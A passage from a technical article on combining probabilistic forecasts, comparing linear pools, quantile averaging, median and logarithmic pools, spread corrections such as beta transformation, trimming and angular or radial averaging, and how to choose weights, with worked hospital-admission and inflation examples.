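Integrating over p turns the first term on the right into the expected square of a draw from the pool, and the second into the expected square of a draw from the quantile average. The pool and the quantile average have the same mean, so the difference between these expected squares equals the difference between the two variances. In the two-normal example this is 3.25 − 1 = 2.25, which is the square of the 1.5 units each component moves to reach N(8.5,1).

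The pool's average squared distance from the two components is about 2.94, higher than the quantile average's. Under the CRPS divergence, the pool's average is lower. Each method therefore gives the most central distribution under its own measure of distance, so centrality alone is not enough to judge which forecast is better.

### Taking the median of the quantiles

A single extreme forecast can shift the quantile average substantially. If a third model forecasts N(22,1), the equally weighted quantile average of the three is N(13,1), far from all of them. Taking the median of the components' quantiles at each level is a robust alternative, and here it gives N(10,1).

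Using the median can also remove the choice between horizontal and vertical combination. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013) showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that, under certain conditions, the median of the CDFs at each value gives the same distribution as the median of the quantiles at each level. It is enough for the number of forecasts to be odd and for their CDFs to be continuous and strictly increasing. With two forecasts, the median is their average, so the two methods can again give different results.

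Hora and colleagues also found that when experts are independent and well calibrated, the median is better calibrated than the linear pool. Taylor and Meng note that the median is still too wide in that case. Another drawback is that the median does not generally preserve the average of the means, which is 13 in this example.

The median has a geometric meaning too. *p-Wasserstein barycenters* (2024) examines barycentres based on other powers of the distance each grain moves. When the power is close to 1, one outlying component among several similar ones has little effect on the barycentre, and at exactly 1 the median of the quantiles is a barycentre. At very high powers, the barycentre approaches the midpoint between the lowest and highest quantiles at each probability level, which in this example would be centred on 14.5.

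### When quantiles cross

An analyst who trusts one model in the centre and another in the tails may want weights that vary with the probability level. The combined quantiles can then decrease as the level rises, which is impossible for a distribution. Suppose the weight on N(7,1) is 0.2 at the 50% level and 0.8 at the 60% level, with the rest on N(10,1). The combined median is 9.40, but the combined 60% quantile is only 7.85.

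The simplest fix is to sort the quantiles, so that 7.85 becomes the median and 9.40 the 60% quantile. Fakoor and colleagues prove that sorting never worsens the total quantile score and strictly improves it whenever the quantiles were out of order. Here it improves the score by the gap between the levels times the gap between the quantiles, 0.1 × 1.55, or about 0.15, whatever the outcome.

### Counts, point masses and joint forecasts

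Quantile averaging suits a single continuous quantity best. If one model gives a 100% chance of no deaths in a small county next week and another gives a 100% chance of three, their quantile average gives a 100% chance of 1.5 deaths, which is not a possible count. The linear pool gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of three.

Averaging quantiles causes a less obvious problem when forecasts mix a point mass with a continuous part. Suppose nine models give a 60% chance of no rain tomorrow and a tenth gives 10%. An average of rainfall amounts is zero only if every amount is zero, and the tenth model's quantiles are positive above the 10% level. The equally weighted quantile average therefore gives only a 10% chance of no rain, the lowest of the ten models' probabilities, compared with 55% for the linear pool.

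Joint forecasts of several quantities are harder still to combine this way, because pairs of numbers have no natural order from lowest to highest and so no ordinary quantile function. An analyst can average the quantiles of each quantity separately, but the result doesn't specify how the quantities vary together. The Wasserstein barycentre extends to joint distributions, but *Statistical data analysis in the Wasserstein space* (2019) calls finding the barycentre of three or more joint distributions "generally a delicate optimisation problem".

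The barycentre can also change the forecasts for the individual quantities. Suppose two models have the same means for influenza and COVID-19 admissions and a variance of 1 for each, but one has a correlation of 0.8 and the other −0.8. Their equally weighted joint barycentre has a correlation of zero and a variance of 0.8 for each disease. Averaging the influenza quantiles alone would keep the influenza variance at 1.

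## When should each average be expected to do better?

The linear pool and the quantile average have the same mean, so the choice between them depends mainly on how wide the combined distribution should be. That depends on the number of forecasts, how overconfident each one is, and how much they disagree about location. Overconfident forecasts should be widened, and the linear pool widens them more when they disagree more. Averaging more forecasts usually makes the mean more accurate, so the combined distribution can be narrower.

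### A small variance model

A simplified example illustrates how the three factors interact. Suppose n models forecast hospital admissions in thousands, and each issues a normal distribution with variance s². Their means are unbiased with expected squared error v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. Let V be the expected squared error of the averaged mean, and D the expected disagreement.

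The quantile average has variance s², and the pool's variance averages s² + D. The right variance is V. The pool is nearer to it exactly when V lies above the midpoint between the two:

s² + D/2 < V.

V and D are linked. Under squared error, the gain from averaging equals the disagreement, so V = v − D. The condition therefore becomes

v − s² > 1.5 D.

The linear pool is justified only if the models are so overconfident that their squared errors exceed their stated variance by more than one and a half times their disagreement.

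With equal correlations, V = v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) and D = v(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n). For four models with v = 4 and ρ = 0.5, V is 2.5 and D is 1.5. The table shows the expected CRPS for different values of each model's predictive variance, assuming jointly normal errors.

| Variance each model states | Variance of quantile average | Average variance of pool | Right variance | CRPS of quantile average | CRPS of pool |
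|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (calibrated) | 4 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.892 | 0.914 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.902 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.929 | 0.910 |

If the models are calibrated, both averages are too wide, and the pool is the wider of the two. The quantile average has exactly the right variance when each model is overconfident, with a stated variance of 2.5. The pool has the right variance only when each model's stated variance is 1, a quarter of its actual squared error.

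The dividing line depends on the number of models. With the same v and ρ, the pool's variance is closer to the truth if two models each have a stated variance below 2.5. This limit falls to 1.75 for four models and 1.3 for ten, and approaches 1 as the number grows.

Bias also affects which average should do better. If all the models are too high by the same amount, V rises but D doesn't, which favours the wider pool. If some are too high and others too low, their biases partly cancel in the averaged mean but still add to the disagreement. Wang and colleagues report Busetti's finding that quantile averaging did better than the linear and logarithmic pools when the individual forecasts had large biases.

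Krüger proves a more general version of the first row for calibrated forecasts. If every component is realistic, the quantile average is underconfident under the CRPS, just as the pool is. The proof requires that outcomes sometimes fall between the components' quantiles. In his example with three forecasters who each see a different variable, the quantile average has a mean variance of 3.5, still above the actual squared error of 2.83. Its CRPS is 0.95, only slightly better than the pool's 0.96. Krüger also proves that, under the same condition, a quantile average of auto-calibrated forecasts is never auto-calibrated.

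Taylor and Meng turn the variance comparison into a rule for forecasters with past data. They recommend the quantile average if both averages were too wide in the past, the linear pool if both were too narrow, and a compromise between the two if the right variance lay in between. The rule assumes that the components have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and the same scale.

### Noise or rival accounts

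Sometimes there are no past outcomes to check. For example, epidemic modellers often project what would happen under a stated scenario, such as a new vaccination campaign, that may never occur as specified. For such cases, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, propose choosing the average according to why the models differ. If each model is a noisy version of one shared distribution, the differences resemble sampling error and should be averaged away, which favours the quantile average. If the models are competing accounts of the world, the differences are real uncertainty about the outcome, which favours the linear pool.

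The variance model can represent both cases. Suppose four models' forecasts each have a variance of 1, and their means scatter around a common centre with variance 1. The expected disagreement is 0.75, so the quantile average has a variance of 1, while the pool has an average variance of 1.75.

- If the scatter is noise and outcomes follow a normal distribution with variance 1 around the common centre, the right variance is 1.25. The extra 0.25 is the error that remains in the average of four noisy means. The quantile average is nearer.
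- If one of the four models is correct and each is equally likely to be the one, the right variance is 1.75, and the pool matches it exactly.

The forecasts can look identical in the two cases. Even if the models differ because of noise, the quantile average has the more accurate variance only when there are more than three models. The average of a few means is still noisy, so with three models the two variances are equally far from the truth, and with two the pool's is exactly right.

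Howerton and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people, all susceptible at the start. Four models, with average transmission rates of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, forecast total infections over 52 weeks and the weekly peak. In one version, immunity was permanent in two models and waned after 26 weeks on average in the other two. The researchers ran each model 100,000 times and combined the resulting distributions with equal weights.

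Total infections depended heavily on the assumption about immunity. With permanent immunity, nobody could catch the disease twice, so the total could not exceed 1,000. With waning immunity, the disease could die out after the first wave, with 500 to 1,000 infections, or persist, with 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool kept a peak in each range. The quantile average moved the second peak to between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that had little probability under either assumption. The pool had the better CRPS for 84% of simulated outcomes.

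The better method can depend on the quantity being forecast, even when the models stay the same. For the weekly peak, the quantile average of the same four models beat the pool for 54% of outcomes overall, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. The peak usually came in the first wave, before immunity had time to wane, so the models' forecasts of it differed mainly because of their transmission rates. The quantile average kept the shape of those forecasts and was sharper than the pool.

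It also matters whether the uncertainty lies between the models or within each one. In another version, every model gave both immunity assumptions equal probability, so each forecast already included the uncertainty and the two averages of total infections were similar. They were also similar when all four models assumed permanent immunity. Immunity waned in half of the simulated futures, but neither method could account for this, because averaging cannot add a possibility that every model has left out.

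Howerton and colleagues then added an outlier with a transmission rate of 2.4. This widened the pool but had little effect on the width of the quantile average. Leaving out the highest and lowest CDF at each value, a method called exterior trimming, improved the pool for 69% of outcomes in the peak forecasts. Among the trimmed and untrimmed versions of both methods, a quantile average was still best for 59% of those outcomes. For total infections, a pool was best for 70% of outcomes.

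These percentages show how often wins occurred but not how large they were, and they depend on which futures the researchers simulated. The true transmission rate matched that of one of the four models in four fifths of the futures and the average of the four models' rates in the rest. Immunity waned in exactly half of the futures. Real epidemics may lie outside the range of all the models.

It can also be hard to tell noise from rival accounts, because modelling teams don't always document their assumptions and one set of forecasts can contain both. Howerton and colleagues suggest that models may fall into groups with similar assumptions, which could call for one method within groups and another between them. In the immunity example, an analyst could average quantiles among the models that share an assumption and then pool the two results. The harm from choosing the wrong method depends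 on the decision. Pooling forecasts that differ only by noise exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes and may prompt drastic measures, while averaging the quantiles of rival accounts may leave hospitals unprepared.

### Why the right variance isn't enough

In the table row with a stated variance of 1.6, the quantile average has the better CRPS even though the pool's average variance is nearer to the truth. The pool scores worse because its width and shape change with the disagreement on each occasion, and in this model the disagreement does not help predict the size of the error. The pool's average width is not the cause, because a normal distribution with the same mean and a variance fixed at the pool's average of 3.1 would have a CRPS of 0.895, better than either.

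The choice depends partly on whether disagreement carries such information in practice. Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, argue that changes in disagreement can add no information beyond the individual forecasts' stated uncertainty. If so, a pool that widens when forecasters disagree is responding to noise. If errors do tend to be larger when forecasters disagree, the pool widens at the right times, unlike the quantile average.

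Long-run averages can also hide changes over time. Suppose the stated variance is always 1 and the disagreement always 0.5, while the right variance is 1 in three weeks out of every four and 4 in the other. The average right variance is 1.75, above the dividing line of 1.25, so the rule selects the pool. But the quantile average has exactly the right variance in three quarters of the weeks, and in the rest both combined distributions are far too narrow.

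A distribution with a larger variance can still have a narrower central interval. In the earlier example of two normal forecasts with a mean of 8,500 admissions and standard deviations of 1,000 and 2,000, the pool has a larger variance than the quantile average, but its central 80% interval is slightly narrower, at 6,601 to 10,399 against 6,578 to 10,422. Its 98% interval is much wider, at about 4,390 to 12,610 against 5,010 to 11,990. A hospital concerned with ordinary weeks and one concerned with rare surges could reasonably prefer different averages. Taylor and Meng suggest that the pool might represent the centre of the true distribution well while the quantile average represents its tails well.

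The quantile average can also score better when it is the more overconfident of the two, as Lichtendahl and colleagues emphasize, because the two averages differ in shape. Even if the forecasts agree on location and the pool is already too narrow, the quantile average can benefit from having more density in the shoulders, between the centre and the tails, and less in the tails. In the example just given, its density at 10,000 admissions is 0.161 per thousand, compared with 0.140 for the pool. If outcomes are normal around 8,500 with a variance of 3 million, both averages are too narrow, with variances of 2.25 million for the quantile average and 2.5 million for the pool. The quantile average still has a slightly better expected CRPS, 982 admissions against 984.

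This effect is small here, and the pool would have the better expected CRPS if the outcomes had a standard deviation of 4,000. The survey evidence that Lichtendahl and colleagues present also favours the quantile average, whether the pool is overconfident or underconfident, but it comes from only one source of forecasts and so cannot establish a general rule.

### Choosing a model or pooling information

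The choice of method reflects a disagreement about what combining forecasts is for. On one view, the analyst doesn't know which model is right and needs a distribution that reflects this doubt. Bayesian model averaging, which follows this view, is a linear pool that weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data. Wang and colleagues explain that with enough data, nearly all the weight usually goes to the best model, so the combination turns into model selection.

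The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* applies similar reasoning to single events. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and you don't know whom to trust, the post recommends averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5%. It rejects taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3.2%.

On the other view, every forecaster may be right given what they know, and the task is to combine their knowledge. The combined forecast should then often be narrower than any of its components. In Krüger's example with three forecasters, someone who saw all three variables would centre the forecast on their sum, with an average variance of 1.5. Both averages centre it on only a third of the sum and are much wider, so neither recovers what the forecasters collectively know.

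Real disagreements can involve both problems. In Krüger's study, the survey forecasts of US inflation were far below the statistical model's in the last quarter of 2008 and the second quarter of 2020. The survey participants had more recent information from within the quarter, and inflation did turn out low. An analyst who saw only the two distributions might have treated them as rival accounts and pooled them, but one who knew why they differed would have had good reason to rely mainly on the survey.

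## Can the spread of a combined distribution be corrected?

Sometimes neither average has the right width. In the four-model example with calibrated forecasts, both are too wide. Forecasters can adjust the spread by reshaping the finished pool, changing the components before pooling them, or using a different averaging rule. Most of these methods have at least one parameter that the analyst has to fit to past forecasts and outcomes.

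### Transforming the pool

The beta-transformed linear pool passes the pool's CDF through a second CDF:

G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + … + wₙFₙ(y)).

B is the CDF of a beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with positive parameters α and β. If both equal 1, B(u) = u and the pool is unchanged. If they are equal and above 1, B is S-shaped and moves probability from the tails to the centre. Equal values below 1 do the opposite, and unequal values also shift the distribution up or down.

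With α = β = 2, for example, B(u) = 3u² − 2u³. The equal pool of N(7,1) and N(10,1) gives a 25% chance of more than 10,000 admissions, and the transformation lowers this to 16%. The central 90% interval shrinks from 5.72–11.28 to 6.39–10.61. The density still has two humps, but they are closer together.

The analyst chooses the weights, α and β together to maximize the average log score on past data. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that if the forecasts and the outcome have continuous distributions over the same range, some α and β always give a PIT variance of 1/12, the value for a calibrated forecast. The plain pool lacks this flexibility. But a PIT variance of 1/12 doesn't guarantee a flat histogram, and two parameters can't flatten a histogram with several peaks.

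*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) describes an extension by Bassetti and colleagues that replaces the single beta CDF with a Bayesian mixture of many beta CDFs. The mixture can correct asymmetric errors and histograms with several peaks, but updating it can take a lot of computation.

Garratt, Henckel and Vahey (2022), in *Empirically-transformed Linear Opinion Pools*, take the correction directly from the historical record. Their method has four steps:

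1. Collect random draws from all the past pooled forecasts into one large historical set.
2. Take draws from the current pool and find the rank of each within that set, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
3. Estimate the CDF of past outcomes, using a smoothing method that assumes no particular family of distributions.
4. Replace each draw with the past outcome's quantile at the draw's rank.

Suppose a draw of 4% inflation is higher than 80% of the historical draws, and the 80% quantile of past inflation is 3.2%. The correction replaces the draw with 3.2%. This corrects the location, spread and skewness together, but it assumes that future outcomes will be distributed much like past ones. It also doesn't guarantee uniform PIT values.

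Garratt and colleagues applied the method to US inflation from 1990 to mid-2020, using an equal pool of 28 deliberately simple statistical models. The transformed pool's CRPS was 0.860 times the plain pool's at the shortest horizon, and 0.789, 0.727 and 0.670 at the next three. The root mean squared error of the combined mean fell by almost as much, to 0.867 times the plain pool's at the shortest horizon and 0.660 at the longest, so much of the gain probably came from correcting where the forecasts were centred. The plain pool predicted too much inflation, with too many outcomes in its lower tail and too few in its upper tail.

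### Changing the components first

The spread-adjusted linear pool rescales every component around its own median and then pools the results. If μᵢ is the median of component i and c is the scaling factor, the combined CDF is

G(y) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(μᵢ + (y − μᵢ)/c).

A value of c below 1 narrows the components and a value above 1 widens them. For symmetric components, the variance is c² times their average variance plus the disagreement, which c doesn't change. With c = 0.75, the pool of N(7,1) and N(10,1) has a variance of 0.56 + 2.25 = 2.81. As c shrinks further, the variance stays above 2.25 and the density turns into two spikes at 7 and 10. The method also can't correct a bias that all the components share.

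Gneiting and Ranjan compared the two adjusted pools with a plain pool, whose weights were also fitted, in three tests. The first simulated three calibrated forecasters, each of whom saw one shared variable and one private one. The second used eight forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, and the third used two models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. The table shows results on data not used for fitting. The target for the PIT variance is 0.083. The log scores for share returns are positive because the returns are small numbers with high densities.

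| Test | Outcomes used for fitting | PIT variance: plain, spread-adjusted, beta | Log score: plain, spread-adjusted, beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 500 | 0.066, 0.081, 0.084 | −1.922, −1.892, −1.886 |
| Temperature | 500 | 0.057, 0.070, 0.072 | −2.010, −1.961, −1.960 |
| Share returns | 4,133 | 0.079, 0.083, 0.084 | 3.469, 3.470, 3.470 |

The two corrections performed almost equally well. The fitted c was 0.78 in the simulation, 0.77 for temperature and 0.94 for share returns, where the plain pool needed little correction. A forecaster who saw every variable in the simulation would expect a log score of about −1.42, so correcting the spread recovered only a small part of the missing information. For share returns, one component modelled changes in volatility and the other modelled the mean. A single model that did both scored 3.473, better than any combination of the two.

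The temperature test also shows why calibrating each component separately can be a mistake. The eight forecasts had standard deviations of 1.96 to 2.21 degrees when fitted one at a time. Fitting one shared standard deviation together with the weights gave 1.57 degrees and a log score of −1.963, close to the adjusted pools' scores.

Knüppel and Krüger propose removing the disagreement instead. Their centered linear pool shifts every component to the combined mean before pooling. Its variance is Σ wᵢσᵢ², the average variance of the components, and its only parameters are the weights. N(7,1) and N(10,1) both become N(8.5,1), so their centered pool is also N(8.5,1). When each component's stated variance is right on average, centering removes half of the plain pool's excess variance.

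Knüppel and Krüger also prove that disagreement is uncorrelated with the squared error of the combined mean if the forecast means and the outcome are jointly normal, the means are unbiased, and the weights minimize the squared error. With other weights, disagreement can be informative about that error. For example, if an analyst gives equal weight to an accurate forecast and a poor one, a large gap between them means the poor forecast has pulled the combined mean far from the accurate one.

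The centered pool is a bad choice when the components are overconfident, because the disagreement it removes may be the only thing making the pool wide enough. In the calibrated four-model example, the centered pool is still too wide, with a variance of 4. Rescaling it by a factor of 0.79 would give the right variance of 2.5 on every occasion and an expected CRPS of 0.892, better than that of either ordinary average.

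Knüppel and Krüger tested such combinations of centering and rescaling on US inflation from 1976 to 2018. They gave equal weight to a forecast based on a professional survey and one from a statistical model. The table shows log scores at the shortest and longest horizons.

| Method | One quarter ahead | Five quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | −1.391 | −1.669 |
| Centered pool | −1.396 | −1.656 |
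| Spread-adjusted pool | −1.399 | −1.650 |
| Beta-transformed pool | −1.411 | −1.660 |
| Centered and spread-adjusted pool | −1.406 | −1.641 |
| Centered and beta-transformed pool | −1.418 | −1.655 |

At the one-quarter horizon, the plain pool scored best, although its lead over the centered pool was not significant. At five quarters, the centered pool was significantly better than the plain one. The beta transformation did not differ significantly from simple centering at any of the five horizons. The spread adjustment beat centering significantly at two horizons, but only under a score based on the mean and variance, not under the log score.

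### Trimming the forecasts

Trimming leaves some forecasts out of the pool. Taylor and Meng describe two versions that Jose and colleagues proposed in 2014. Exterior trimming removes the outermost forecasts, which narrows the pool, and interior trimming removes the central ones, which widens it. To identify the outermost or central forecasts, the analyst can rank whole forecasts by their means or rank the CDFs separately at each possible outcome. The only parameter is the number of forecasts to remove.

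Suppose five models forecast admissions with means of 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11 thousand, each with a variance of 1. Their equally weighted pool has a mean of 8 and a variance of 5. Removing the lowest and highest forecasts (exterior trimming) reduces the variance to 1.67, while removing only the middle forecast raises it to 6. Both leave the mean at 8 because the forecast means are symmetric around it. If the highest mean were 21 instead of 11, exterior trimming would also move the combined mean from 10 to 8.

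With only a few forecasts, trimming can change the spread only in large steps. It also depends on the forecasts being different, so if all five models issued the same overconfident distribution, neither version would change anything. Exterior trimming can't go further than the median, which can still be too wide.

### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities instead of adding them. Each density is raised to the power of its weight, and a constant k makes the total probability 1:

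g(y) = k · f₁(y)^w₁ · … · fₙ(y)^wₙ.

If the components are normal, so is the result. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is the weighted sum of the components' precisions:

1/σ² = Σ wᵢ/σᵢ².

For two equally weighted normals with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the logarithmic pool has a precision of ½(1 + 1/9) = 0.556, which gives a standard deviation of 1.34. The quantile average has a standard deviation of 2 and the centered pool 2.24. Disagreement between the means does not widen any of these three. The linear pool also has a standard deviation of 2.24 if the means agree, but a larger one if they don't.

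The logarithmic pool also moves towards the narrower forecast. N(7,1) and N(10,9) combine to give N(7.3,1.8), whereas the other averages have a mean of 8.5. This is useful if the forecast is narrow because it draws on better information, but harmful if it is merely overconfident. In addition, if one forecast with a positive weight assigns zero density to a value, so does the pool, however likely that value is under the other forecasts.

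The weights usually sum to 1, but an analyst can correct the spread by changing their total. Raising the total narrows a logarithmic pool of normals without moving its mean. In the calibrated four-model example, weights that sum to 1.6 would reduce the variance from 4 to the correct 2.5.

Generalized linear pools can also involve a logarithm, but they apply it to the CDFs. They choose a link function h and compute the combined CDF G from

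h(G(y)) = Σ wᵢ h(Fᵢ(y)).

With h(u) = u this is the linear pool, and with h(u) = log u it is the geometric mean of the CDFs, which differs from the logarithmic pool. For example, at 8,500 admissions, the CDFs of N(7,1) and N(10,1) are 0.933 and 0.067, and their geometric mean is 0.25. This gives a 75% chance of more than 8,500 admissions, while the logarithmic pool gives 50%.

Gneiting and Ranjan extend their result about the linear pool to many generalized pools of continuous forecasts. These pools also can't make perfect use of differing ideal forecasts if their positive weights sum to at most 1. Larger weights can remove this limitation. In one of their examples, two forecasters each see one of two independent signals about an event. The correct combination converts the two probabilities into normal quantiles, adds these with weights above 1 and converts the sum back into a probability.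 If both signals are standard normal and both forecasters give the event an 80% chance, the correct combined probability is 99%.

### Averaging at an angle

Angular averaging, proposed by Taylor and Meng, is a compromise between the linear pool and the quantile average. It averages the CDFs along parallel lines that slope downwards to the right, whereas the linear pool uses vertical lines and the quantile average uses horizontal ones. Each sloping line crosses each rising CDF once. The analyst averages the horizontal positions and the heights of the crossing points to get one point on the combined CDF. Repeating this for many parallel lines traces the whole curve.

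One line that falls by 0.2 in probability for every thousand admissions crosses the CDF of N(7,1) at 8,000 admissions and a probability of 0.841, and the CDF of N(10,1) at 9,902 admissions and a probability of 0.461. The midpoint between these crossings is 8,951 admissions and 0.651, so the combined forecast gives a 65.1% chance of at most 8,951 admissions. For the same outcome, the linear pool gives 56.1% and the quantile average gives 67.4%.

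The only extra parameter is the angle θ between the lines and the horizontal. Its meaning depends on the units of the outcome, so Taylor and Meng first rescale the horizontal axis to a length of 1. They then try every whole number of degrees from 0 to 90 and keep the angle with the best score on past data. Small changes in the angle can matter when the lines are nearly vertical. When Taylor and Meng combine two normals three standard deviations apart, as in the admissions example, the combined density has two humps only if the angle is above about 85 degrees.

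Angular averaging preserves the weighted average of the means, and its CRPS is never worse than the weighted average of the components' CRPS. If the components differ, its variance is lower than the linear pool's. If they also share a scale and a symmetric, single-peaked shape, the variance rises steadily with the angle, from the quantile average's to the linear pool's. In that case, no angle gives the right spread when the quantile average and the linear pool are both too wide or both too narrow, so the method can't correct the spread in the calibrated four-model example.

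### Averaging along rays

A single angle applies the same compromise across the whole distribution, but the best angle may differ between the tails and the centre. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, developed radial averaging after finding that the better average for COVID-19 deaths changed gradually across the quantiles. The method averages along lines that spread out from one or more focal points, so the slope varies across the distribution.

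To use horizontal averaging in the tails and vertical averaging in the centre, the analyst places one focal point on the bottom edge of the CDF plot and another directly above it on the top edge. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a ray from the lower focal point, upwards and to the left.
2. Find where the ray crosses each component's CDF.
3. Average the horizontal positions and the heights of the crossings to get a point on the combined CDF.
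4. Rotate the ray from nearly horizontal to vertical, repeating steps 2 and 3, to trace the left half of the curve.
5. Do the same with rays from the upper focal point, downwards and to the right, to trace the right half.

The table describes three rays from a focal point at 8,500 admissions and a probability of zero. Each ray's slope is the rise in probability for every thousand fewer admissions.

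| Slope of the ray | Crossing with N(7,1) | Crossing with N(10,1) | Radial average | Quantile average at the same value | Linear pool at the same value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5,453 at 6.1% | 7,802 at 1.4% | 6,627 at 3.7% | 3.1% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 7,280 at 61.0% | 8,392 at 5.4% | 7,836 at 33.2% | 25.3% | 40.7% |
| 5 | 8,319 at 90.6% | 8,487 at 6.5% | 8,403 at 48.6% | 46.1% | 48.7% |

The result is close to the quantile average in the tail and to the linear pool near the centre. Placing the focal points at the left and right ends of the plot, halfway up, reverses this pattern. A single focal point in the bottom right corner gives horizontal averaging in the left tail and vertical averaging in the right. This can help when the components' left tails are too long and their right tails too short, or vice versa. If a single focal point moves infinitely far towards the bottom right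 or top left, the rays become parallel and the method becomes angular averaging.

Yu and colleagues show that, with suitable focal points, the radial average with horizontal tails can be sharper than the quantile average, and the version with vertical tails can be wider than the linear pool. This flexibility requires more fitting, because each freely placed focal point has two coordinates. They also describe a version with three focal points in which the position of the middle one determines the other two. It has only two parameters but includes the versions with one and two focal points described above.

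### Corrections that change over time

A correction fitted once to all past data removes the average error, but the error may change over time. If a pool is too wide in some periods and too narrow in others, its overall PIT histogram can look flat, and a fixed correction will then do almost nothing. Wu and Griffin therefore update the correction after every outcome. They transform the pool's CDF with either a beta CDF or a spline, which is a curve made of joined pieces. The spline can also correct histograms with several peaks.

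Their first method moves the parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest log score. It runs five versions that adapt at different speeds, including one that never changes, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. Their second method adds a correction that doesn't require waiting for outcomes. A small neural network uses eight features of the current forecast, such as its spread, skewness and tail lengths, to predict how the forecast needs to change. The first method then corrects the errors that remain.

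Wu and Griffin tested both methods in seven simulated settings with 20 forecasters and about 2,000 periods. In the two settings where the pool had a constant bias or was always too narrow, a fixed correction, re-estimated regularly on all past data, worked best. There, the first method's log score was worse by 0.015 to 0.021 per period. Overall, the first method did worse than the fixed correction in six of the seven settings, including some in which the errors drifted, because it kept adjusting to changes after they had happened.

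The exception was a setting in which the forecasters' means switched between close agreement and wide scatter. In that setting, the first method beat the fixed correction by 0.072 per period with the spline and 0.091 with the beta CDF. Adding the network raised these gains to 0.094 and 0.118. When the forecasters began to scatter, the network detected the wider pool and improved the score at once, while the first method had still gained little after 30 periods.

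The results with real data were weaker. For monthly returns of nine currencies against the US dollar, the pool was already close to calibrated, and no correction improved its log score significantly. Wu and Griffin explain that the expected gain in log score can never exceed the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from the uniform distribution. Another combination method, Bayesian predictive synthesis, produced intervals that were too wide, but updating a beta correction for its forecasts improved the log score significantly for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen, by up to 0.05 per month.

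The pool of four models tended to overpredict US inflation. Every correction made its PIT values pass the uniformity tests, but none significantly improved the overall log score. The clearest benefit was in the intervals, where the updated beta correction improved the 95% interval's score by about 9%.

### What extra parameters cost

Every fitted parameter adds estimation error. Under a standard large-sample approximation, the expected loss in log score is k/(2n) per forecast, where k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of independent past outcomes. This gives a rough idea of how much data a correction needs before its benefit exceeds the loss from estimating it.

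In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, the beta transformation improved the log score by 0.036. Estimating its two extra parameters from n past outcomes has an expected loss of 1/n, so the gain would disappear with fewer than about 30 outcomes. For share returns the gain was only 0.001, and it would take about 1,000 outcomes to offset the loss. How many outcomes are needed therefore depends on how badly calibrated the pool is before the transformation.

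The spline that Wu and Griffin used for inflation had 13 parameters, fitted to at most 150 past outcomes. The approximation gives an expected loss of 13/300, or 0.043, and the fixed spline lowered the log score by 0.045. That difference was not statistically significant, and the close match is partly luck, since the spline also corrected some real errors. In a shorter evaluation period of 100 quarters, the spline lowered the score by 0.133, which was significant, and the fixed beta correction lowered it by 0.068. Even a two-parameter correction can therefore do harm when the errors it corrects don't persist.

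Garratt and colleagues also found that the beta transformation did little in small samples. When they repeated Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation with outcomes reshaped to match the skewed distribution of US inflation, the beta-transformed pool scored about the same as an equally weighted plain pool. Their own method improved the CRPS by around 10% to 15% on average at every sample size from 100 to 500, but this was a favourable test because the distribution of outcomes stayed the same throughout.

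An analyst can have less to learn from than the number of recorded outcomes would suggest. Forecasts of weekly hospital admissions during one epidemic wave tend to have similar errors several weeks in a row, so 50 weeks may contain far fewer than 50 independent errors. Gneiting and Ranjan accept that the plain linear pool, despite its theoretical faults, may be the best choice when past data are scarce.

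## How should the weights be chosen?

The simplest method is to give each of n forecasts a weight of 1/n. Equal weights ignore the forecasters' past records, yet Wang and colleagues report that simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should win in large samples. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equally weighted average came third for yearly series.

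### Why estimated weights can lose to equal ones

The usual explanation is estimation error, which is easiest to see with point forecasts. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have expected squared errors of 1 and 1.2, and their errors have a covariance of 0.6. A formula that Bates and Granger published in 1969 gives a best weight of 60% on the first forecast. This weight gives the combination an expected squared error of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for equal weights. But the analyst has to estimate the weight from past errors. With n independent past outcomes, this adds about 0.84/n to the expected squared error, so the estimated weight has a lower expected squared error than equal weights only when n is more than about 84.

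Estimated weights need fewer past outcomes to beat equal weights when the forecasts differ more in quality. If the second forecast had an expected squared error of 3, the combined forecast's expected squared error would be 0.36 higher with equal weights than with the best weights, and a few past outcomes would be enough for estimated weights to do better. Estimation gets harder with more forecasters because the general formula uses every variance and covariance of the errors, which makes 210 values for twenty forecasters.

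Recent results on weighting forecasters by past performance are mixed. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, compared the simple mean of point forecasts with three methods that use only past performance. One weights forecasters by the inverse of their error variance, one keeps only those who have improved the group's average, and one also allows for correlated errors. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025, these methods did worse than the simple mean in eight of nine comparisons, covering GDP growth, unemployment and inflation. With forecasts of Walmart sales from the M5 competition, they did better in 13 of 15. Su and colleagues suggest that the survey's changing membership made past performance a less reliable guide.

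They also tried a regression that allowed negative weights and did not require the weights to sum to 1. With 20 teams and only 21 days of past sales, its error was more than six times that of the simple mean.

### Maximizing the past log score

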